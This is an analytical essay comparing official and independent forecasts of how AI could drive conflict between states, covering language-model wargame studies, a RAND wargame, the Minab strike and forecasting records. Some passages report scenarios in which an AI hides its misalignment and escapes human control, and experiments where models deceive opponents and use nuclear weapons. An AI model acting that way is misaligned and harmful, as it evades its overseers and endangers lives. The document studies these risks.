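The National Intelligence Council and the military planners mostly describe a balance of power that changes over decades, while Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one that could change within months. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve, but even very fast research might take years to produce military power. Fearon argues that an AI system could produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and reorganise the armed forces around the new weapon, often against the wishes of those who preferred the old one. He thinks the largest military gains may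 go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no new factories. That may be why *AI 2027* and "Take-Off" both describe a lead that could leave a rival unable to see or to defend itself. Fearon concedes that an advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen one side's conventional forces, at least for a while. If both sides had similar capabilities, though, neither could be sure its own systems would work, and he thinks this might make both more cautious.

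The other disagreement, over whether AI is a tool, a prize or an actor with its own aims, affects what governments should do. The Council and the planners treat AI mostly as a tool, which suggests testing it carefully and maintaining communication with rivals. The Commission also treated it as a prize, but didn't conclude that a rival might fight to stop America from winning it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, does. If it is right, making American AI more reliable doesn't remove the danger and may increase it, because the rival fears the size of America's lead. If AI systems are also actors with their own aims, as in *AI 2027*, governments could sign a sensible treaty and still find that they no longer control the systems it covers.

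### How far the 2026 British scenarios have moved

The Government Office for Science has moved towards the nongovernmental accounts on most of these points. The clearest comparison is between *AI 2027* and the Office's scenarios with a single dominant AI system, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" (2023) and "Take-Off" (2026).

| | "Knife's Edge" (2023) | "Take-Off" (2026) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
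| Who controls the best AI | A private company | A partnership between the US government and American companies | An American company, with growing government oversight |
| Is it safe? | It has passed every agreed check | It is misaligned and hides this | It is misaligned and hides this, until a leak |
| When it arrives | By 2030 | 2029 | 2027 |
| What a lead could bring | A better competitive position | The power to leave a rival defenceless | The power to leave a rival defenceless |
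| Relations between the powers | Competition, with slow progress on cooperation | An arms race without a specific crisis | Sabotage, a bombing plan and preparations to invade Taiwan |

"Take-Off" resembles *AI 2027* more than it resembles its predecessor, except in the last row of the table. Their dates are closer than they look, because Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI is later than 2027. In the 2026 scenario, states use AI and compete for it, but it also acts on its own, and the Government Office for Science calls it probably the greatest threat to national security. The remaining difference is that *AI 2027* shows how the fear of falling behind leads to particular decisions, while "Take-Off" goes no further than describing recklessness and the risk of miscalculation.

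"Take-Off" is one of five stories, none of them a prediction. In its findings, the Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm without government intervention, possibly through systems operating outside human control. On relations between states, it predicts only continued competition and spheres of influence led by the United States and China. The Office's own forecasts have therefore moved closer to nongovernmental accounts on loss of control than on war.

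## What experiments and real crises show about AI and escalation

Researchers can't compare the same nuclear crisis with and without AI advisers, so they use simulations. Some studies put language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries, while others ask people to command hypothetical machines. Real crises provide better evidence about how leaders behave, but usually little about how much they relied on software.

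### Language models as national leaders

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024) told five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

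Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer ones in a more demanding game. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises, each between two fictional nuclear superpowers and lasting up to 40 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and informed only that side.

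At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
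| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.

Only Gemini ever chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, once after choosing a final nuclear warning and once after choosing a larger campaign of tactical strikes. Both choices were below all-out war, but close enough that a single accident could lead to it.

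The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a minimal one, and no model chose any of them in the whole tournament. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

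Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and usually won. Its opponents had learned to dismiss its threats, and some were still predicting restraint on the turn when it struck. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters like, gave the model a strong preference for restraint that facing certain defeat could override. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. Whatever the cause, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

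The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of higher stakes. The prompts also pushed towards escalation. They gave one side's leader a taste for risk, and every game had a winner, so a losing model had little reason to settle. The results are good evidence that these models don't treat the first use of a nuclear weapon as unthinkable, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would recommend it to a real government.

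### A larger test with a different answer

Nobody appears to have replicated Payne's tournament, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to test eight models, including GPT-5.2. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and from Scale AI, which sells a language model for military planning. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

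In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because his games contained about 31 choices each, counting both players. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. The remaining difference from Payne's 95% presumably comes from the way he set up his crises and from things that a single question leaves out, such as an opponent who retaliates.

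The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and use in only three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect actual policy rather than prejudice, since some states, including Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

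When the researchers put the same escalation question to the same model five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

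Multiple-choice formats may also make models look more rigid than they are. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options and propose their own. In the arms control scenarios, models did this in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The refusal to concede in Payne's games may therefore be partly due to the options available.

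### The same game with human experts

Neither study has a human baseline. If experienced officials would recommend a nuclear strike in 1% of the CSIS scenarios, the models are roughly as cautious as people, but if officials would never recommend one, the models are dangerous.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older AI models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

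How aggressive the models were also depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players or simply asked it what the team would do. The discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the influence of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. This is a serious weakness when a model stands in for a committee, because a real committee may include somebody who objects. The experiments are therefore limited as evidence about war between governments. They are better evidence about software that gives advice, which is the role AI has in "Orbits".

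### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) tested how people behave when they command autonomous forces. Its wargame set China against the United States and allies including Japan. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account that December.

In one wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the ship was not very modern. American and Japanese forces then exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side, and the blockade failed.

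China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When its opponents sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the United States found this intolerable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. If the game had continued, the United States would have considered attacking China's carriers.

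RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Foundation's account, a disagreement about what a machine is worth is more prominent than speed. Sinking a ship with nobody aboard may have looked like a small step to China, but its opponents eventually responded to a series of such steps by killing people. This fits the definition of inadvertent escalation well, and it could happen at any speed.

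RAND expects the risk to be lowest when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and highest when those roles are reversed. In the game, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. An army that drew its lessons from this game might well conclude that caution is a disadvantage.

RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, including one that neither side predicted, but not how likely it is, because other players might have stopped after the failed blockade. Neither country had deployed such forces on a large scale by 2020, so the machines in the game behaved as people at the time imagined they would.

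### Could AI steady a crisis?

Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to measure its effect. The best real example of a machine nearly causing a nuclear war involved no machine learning. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. A government that completely trusted a newer system might have no officer in that role, or might have one who no longer questioned its warnings.

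Horowitz also describes how AI could help. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, which is valuable as missiles get faster. Well-tested algorithms might also make fewer errors than tired or badly trained people.

Early warning has to be accurate as well as fast, and attacks are so rare that even a good system can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on any given day. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

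0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

If better software cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, the figure would rise to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but an improvement of that size would help a leader decide. However, 100,000 days is about 274 years, so nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching the system run. Engineers would have to rely on simulated attacks and false alarms. A government could therefore be justified in buying the better system and still be wrong to remove the officer who, like Petrov, judges whether an alarm is real.

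Like Fearon, Horowitz doubts that AI will soon expose the forces a country needs for retaliation. At sea, for example, small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from countries that already doubt they could retaliate. His seems the most useful of the 2026 assessments because it identifies which countries to watch.

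Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, are more worried about the politicians' side of the decision. They describe two ways existing AI could take a country into a war. An automated defence might respond to a cyberattack or an adversary's drones in a way that amounts to starting a war. More mundanely, leaders might rely on software that predicts what an adversary will do. Companies have reportedly already tested such software. Erskine and Miller call their argument speculative, but they also describe direct use of AI in these decisions as "imminent and inevitable". This last claim is stronger than their evidence, which comes mainly from other fields, such as medicine and criminal justice, and from technology companies' growing work for the armed forces.

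Erskine and Miller are more persuasive about safeguards. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that AI can also influence such a decision by informing the person who makes it or by changing the nuclear balance, and a promise of human control addresses neither. *Promise or Peril?* (McCauley 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, similarly argues that AI advice could change the thresholds for war, with serious consequences for escalation.

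### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In 2025 India and Pakistan went through a crisis that resembled the opening of "Orbits", a scenario the National Intelligence Council had published eight years earlier. In April gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

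The Council had therefore picked a plausible place and dispute, and even the right river. But it reversed the order of events, since the treaty in "Orbits" collapses before the explosions, and it expected a nuclear weapon to end the fighting. The two governments actually stopped after four days of conventional strikes, amid diplomatic pressure from Washington and elsewhere. How much that pressure mattered is disputed, and India denies that anyone mediated.

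We can learn little about AI from this. The parts of the scenario that came true didn't depend on AI, and the public record doesn't show whether software affected how either government interpreted the other's signals. The peaceful outcome isn't strong evidence against the scenario either. Even if a crisis like this had a one in ten chance of going nuclear, it would end without a nuclear explosion nine times out of ten.

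Both sides relied heavily on drones, which let them strike without risking pilots. RAND's wargame suggests that losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew, but also that attacks are easier to order when no crew is at risk. Four days of fighting is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, offers more direct evidence about AI in combat. According to press reports, Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, was running on Claude when it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams would have been working in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single strike, but it does show how much checking people had to do.

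One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing American officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The causes may overlap. If a database still lists a school as a military site, even software that works perfectly will pass on the mistake, and a person approving targets in a hurry may not catch it. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Whatever the answer, the case is a reason not to assume that a human in the loop will have the time or information to correct an error.

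Governments had already chosen to fight, and the error was in whom they killed, so Minab is not a case of AI causing a war. The same mistake in a tense but peaceful border region could lead to escalation, though that is an inference from Minab.

### Which routes have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for escalation through misread signals. Petrov's false alarm was a real event, RAND's players misjudged one another's moves, and the CSIS results show that current models can give contradictory advice about the same crisis. Each of these covers only part of the path from a misread signal to escalation. There is still no publicly documented case in which an AI system misread a government's signal and leaders escalated as a result.

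The evidence on machine speed is thinner. RAND's finding comes from a single game, and the strikes on Iran show how fast AI can help armed forces attack once a war is under way. Payne put the models under deadline pressure by limiting the number of turns, so the results are weak evidence of how a human commander would act with 30 seconds to decide.

Payne also tested the fear of falling behind, using scenarios in which one power was rising and the other declining. In every one of those games, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. But the instructions for at least some of them included the premise that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating it. The argument that states might fight a preventive war over AI still rests on the bargaining model and older history.

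Only argument supports the idea that loss of control over AI could cause a war between states. The models in Payne's games deceived their opponents, as players in such a game might be expected to do. None of these experiments gave a model a goal that its own government didn't share and tested whether it would start a war to protect that goal.

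## What governments can say and how well their scenarios have held up

Government authors mostly describe milder futures than nongovernmental authors do. They may think war is less likely, they may be unable to publish what they think, or they may have expected AI to improve too slowly to be worth fighting a war over. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they see only the published text. In August 2025, however, the US government openly refused to publish a report that its analysts had drafted.

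### The end of *Global Trends*

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation intended to shrink her office by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI 2025). She wrote to staff that day that two units had "operated as hubs for injecting partisan priorities" (quoted in Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*). One was the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*. She abolished the group and withheld the 2025 edition it had already drafted.

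ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says Gabbard's team found that the draft violated professional analytic standards. It also says the draft's politics conflicted with all of the president's security priorities, but gives no example. ODNI argues that three intelligence centres Gabbard cut back duplicated the work of other offices, and it estimates the savings. It offers no such argument or estimate for the Strategic Futures Group, which it accuses of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda.

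ODNI faulted the draft for both poor analysis and conflict with the president's priorities, without separating the two complaints. The first would be a good reason to send a draft back, but the second isn't an analytical flaw, because a forecast can be both unwelcome and correct. It's therefore hard to know whether ODNI would have accepted a better-argued draft with the same conclusions.

Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, replied in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that little else the agencies produce is as detached from current policy debates as the Global Trends reports. The reports look 15 to 20 years ahead and mostly identify problems without proposing solutions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also denied that the series had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report,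 breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told The New York Times that the problem was climate change, an awkward subject for an administration that supports fossil fuels.

Pillar somewhat overstates how detached the series is from current policy. The National Intelligence Council timed each edition to help a president write a strategy, and a warning about the climate in 2045 has obvious implications for energy policy today. He is more convincing when he rejects the charge that a few officials captured the series. For the previous edition, the Council thanked the Brookings Institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, RAND and many other outside bodies. Consulting so many people makes a plot unlikely, though it wouldn't correct a bias that officials and think tanks share.

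Climate change is the only disputed subject that the former officials identified, and there is no public account of what the draft said about AI or war. The cancellation shows that a director can stop an entire report partly because it conflicts with the president's agenda, but it isn't evidence that anyone suppressed a warning about AI. Its effect on later reports may matter more, since analysts who have seen a director abolish a team over a draft have reason to be careful with their own.

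The series would also be hard to revive quickly. A new edition usually came out in the first months of a presidential term, after long preparation under the previous administration. A president who took office in January 2029 could have one that spring only if the outgoing administration had already rebuilt the team.

### Who looks ahead in Washington now

The National Intelligence Council still exists, and the annual threat assessment continues but mostly covers the coming year. Gabbard herself left in May 2026. A scholar quoted in Defense Priorities' *Tulsi Gabbard Takes the Exit Ramp* (2026) thought her tenure showed how easily an office without a clear mission can become politicised.

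Her successor, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The White House has also launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out its accord with six AI developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). This work mainly concerns how companies behave, not how states might come to fight. Clayton's two roles are also awkward to combine, because the agencies that would have to judge whether American AI policy makes war more likely now answer to someone who helps make that policy.

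The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is the closest thing to a successor to the Strategic Futures Group. Congress required it in the defence act for 2026, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy defence secretary and the country's second most senior military officer lead the committee. It has to forecast AI development up to and including artificial general intelligence, assess what America's adversaries may do with it, plan defences, and consider how commanders can override AI systems. None of its six tasks mentions escalation or how a rival might react to an American lead.

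The committee has published no findings, and its report isn't due until 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April. The Pentagon didn't have to announce this, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it missed the deadline. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before it reports.

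Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to do more. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). A June draft amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

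The report will test how candid officials are in public. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish an unclassified version but allows a classified annex. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". If the committee concluded that haste could help start a war, it would be contradicting him, which it could do more easily in the annex.

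### Taiwan and "strategically sensitive areas"

British ministers haven't publicly cancelled a set of AI scenarios, so any evidence of constraint on what the scenarios can say has to come from the texts and their dates. The Government Office for Science begins its 2026 edition with "This is not a statement of policy". Such disclaimers may help the authors write freely, because ministers don't have to defend every imagined disaster. The 15-month delay before the first edition appeared isn't clear evidence of constraint either, because Britain's election and change of government in that time could explain much of it.

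The wording of "Take-Off", the most dangerous of the 2026 scenarios, is better evidence of caution. In the scenario's paragraph on relations between states, the Government Office for Science refers to "wider uncertainty about regional security dynamics in strategically sensitive areas". It mentions attempts to obtain AI technology "through illicit means" without suggesting who is making them. The annex names Taiwan and explains its importance for chips, but an official who reads only the scenario may not work out that Taiwan is the most likely area.

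The Office applies this caution unevenly. In the outlook to 2040 for "Slow Burn", it warns that China could overtake the United States in AI. In the outlook for "Open Frontier", an almost identical sentence has "an adversary nation" in place of China. The difference seems more like the work of different editors than the result of a firm rule.

Other official bodies have been more direct. The Ministry of Defence discusses China's position on Taiwan by name, and in one of the National Intelligence Council's 2021 scenarios China coerces Taiwan into talks on unification. A science office writing for every department has less reason to risk a diplomatic quarrel by naming a place. Private researchers don't have to worry about this, and Aylward and colleagues asked strategists whether China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. 21% strongly agreed, up from 15% in each of the two previous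 surveys.

In one recent British case, outsiders could compare a published assessment with the original. In January 2026 the government released a report on the security risks of environmental destruction. It was a shortened version of a Joint Intelligence Committee assessment, and the full text leaked to The Times, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New environmental intelligence assessment points to catastrophic security risks*. The case shows that British officials sometimes publish less than they have written, even on a subject with no obvious enemy. But an intelligence assessment differs from a set of scenarios, and nothing indicates that a franker version of the AI scenarios exists.

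### A Chinese party journal on human survival

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan that was much blunter than one might expect from Chinese official writers. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of self-improvement, AI might develop unexpected goals, which could even threaten human survival.

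Qing Yuan also warns that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. American officials emphasised the same dangers in "Orbits" and in the report of the National Security Commission on AI.

Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted the passage in full eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it wasn't an editor's oversight. The party press had also covered the subject before. In February, a People's Daily commentator had interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran the interview in English under a headline that continued "Better slow than sorry". An essay in *Qiushi* carries more political weight than an interview in which a scientist gives his own opinion.

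Qing Yuan is vaguer about other governments. Qing blames unnamed "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs that damage trust between the great powers and make it harder to cooperate on military AI. The United States is obviously the main target. The passage on military risks names no country, including China.

Beijing also risks little by writing openly about extinction. It can warn of a danger to all of humanity without blaming anyone in particular, and the warning supports its argument for global governance of AI, including through the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The British scenarios have a similar imbalance, apparently because officials find it easier to write about human extinction than about a war over Taiwan. The Government Office for Science states plainly that AI could cause existential harm but is reluctant to discuss "sensitive areas".

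Diplomatic caution can therefore explain why some scenarios lack named enemies and specific crises. It's a poor explanation for why almost none include a preventive war, because officials could have described one between two unnamed powers. They were willing to write about a nuclear explosion in South Asia and a long war involving NATO. More likely, official authors didn't expect until recently that AI would give any country a sudden lead worth fighting over.

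### What *Global Trends* foresaw

Pillar credits earlier editions of *Global Trends* with recognising the possibility of global pandemics and rising migration. The 2017 scenario "Islands" includes a pandemic in 2023 that cuts travel and trade. COVID-19 arrived three years earlier than that, but a government that had prepared for such a pandemic would have been better off.

The National Intelligence Council also did fairly well on military uses of AI. In a 2021 report looking ahead to 2040, it forecast that armed forces would need AI to process sensor data and prepare options. American forces were reportedly using AI in much this way against Iran by early 2026.

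The Council's main omission was AI that could do many different kinds of work. Its 2021 report described systems that were good at narrow tasks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about 20 months later, in November 2022. By 2026 a general-purpose model could write software, and the press had reported that one was part of a military targeting system. The Council's report did not rule this out before 2040, so the omission was more a failure of imagination than a wrong forecast, but it left a president who relied on the report with no warning of how soon this might happen.

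### The British low-capability scenarios meet the proofs of autumn 2026

The Government Office for Science had much more evidence by June 2026 but still set part of its range too low. In its "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios, AI systems in 2030 "remain limited at producing novel insights". The office defines the bottom of its capability scale similarly, as AI that can support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

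Less than four months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than the standard ones. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

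Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem (Lance Fortnow, October 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Anthropic presented its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. In November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed the same pattern that month.

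The British officials can partly defend their scenarios, because in both low-capability ones AI outperforms experts in fields where answers are easy to verify, and mathematics is the clearest example of such a field. But the examples the Government Office for Science gives in those scenarios are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics replaces optimisation only in the two middle scenarios, and in one of those AI has these abilities from 2029. A new mathematical construction is also a novel insight, whether or not a computer can check the proof.

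The proofs refute at most part of each scenario. In both, people remain better at negotiating, setting goals and making sensitive judgements, the abilities that matter most in a crisis, and a theorem is little evidence either way about that. "Slow Burn" is no longer a realistic lower limit for planning in science or code-breaking. The cyberwarfare and the conflict in East Asia in "Open Frontier" are as plausible as they were in June, because neither depends on AI being bad at mathematics.

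### Who forecast AI best

Like officials, other forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Group | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions | Too slow, among the worst |
| The general public | Too slow, among the worst |
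| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too optimistic |

The errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He suggests adjusting company leaders' predictions for delay, because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

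This was only one period, and AI progress during it was fast. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate at such times, but not during a slowdown. Other evidence is also more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent to a survey had been close on most benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

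The two findings are compatible, because Epoch AI looked at forecasts for the end of 2025, while much of the progress that surprised Todd came in 2026. The one big miss in the Epoch AI survey was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where respondents underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. This miss matters for war because hacking may be the quickest way to use a lead in AI.

Some private forecasters publish their track records. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The grades are self-assigned, and a hit rate means little unless we know how bold the predictions were. Readers can still check each verdict, whereas official scenarios usually contain no prediction to check.

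Given Todd's results, expectations of slow AI progress are a good explanation for why the older official scenarios were mild. If nearly everyone underestimated AI, officials could have left out a sudden and decisive lead even without censorship. The British scenarios became darker between 2023 and 2026, as AI improved. But international tensions also rose over those years, so AI progress can't explain all of the change.

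### Very little to score on war

A forecast of a war over AI has to get both the technology and the politics right, and neither the superforecasters nor Kokotajlo and his colleagues have shown that they can do both. The superforecasters became known for forecasting geopolitics and then did badly on AI. The timing for AI in *AI 2027* has held up fairly well, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede that Beijing hasn't yet reacted as they imagined.

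A few older claims about war are specific enough to compare with events. For the 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned three workshops on the security environment of 2025. The Long Term Strategy Group's *2025 Security Environment* summarised them, with a disclaimer that the views were not the Council's. In the summary's baseline scenario, existing trends would continue to make war between states rarer and less important.

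| Claim | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long Term Strategy Group: war between states becomes rarer and less important by 2025 | 2008 | Wrong on importance, at least: Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| National Intelligence Council: the risk of war between states rises over two decades | 2017 | Consistent with events so far, but no number to score |
| British scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI": a conflict interrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025 | 2023 | Did not happen, though it was never a forecast |
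| "Orbits": a nuclear weapon explodes in South Asia in 2028 | 2017 | Not yet due |
| Aylward and colleagues: more than 40% of respondents expect a world war within ten years | 2026 | Not yet due |

None of the claims whose dates have passed is about a war that AI caused or made worse. The absence of a war between great powers since 2021 is also only weak evidence about the risk of one. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of such a war at 0.5% a year and another puts it at 2%. The chance of five years without one is then about 97.5% (0.995⁵) on the first estimate and about 90.4% (0.98⁵) on the second. Five peaceful years therefore favour the first estimate by only 1.08 to 1. If the yearly chances stayed the same, it would take about 150 years of peace to favour the first estimate by ten to one.
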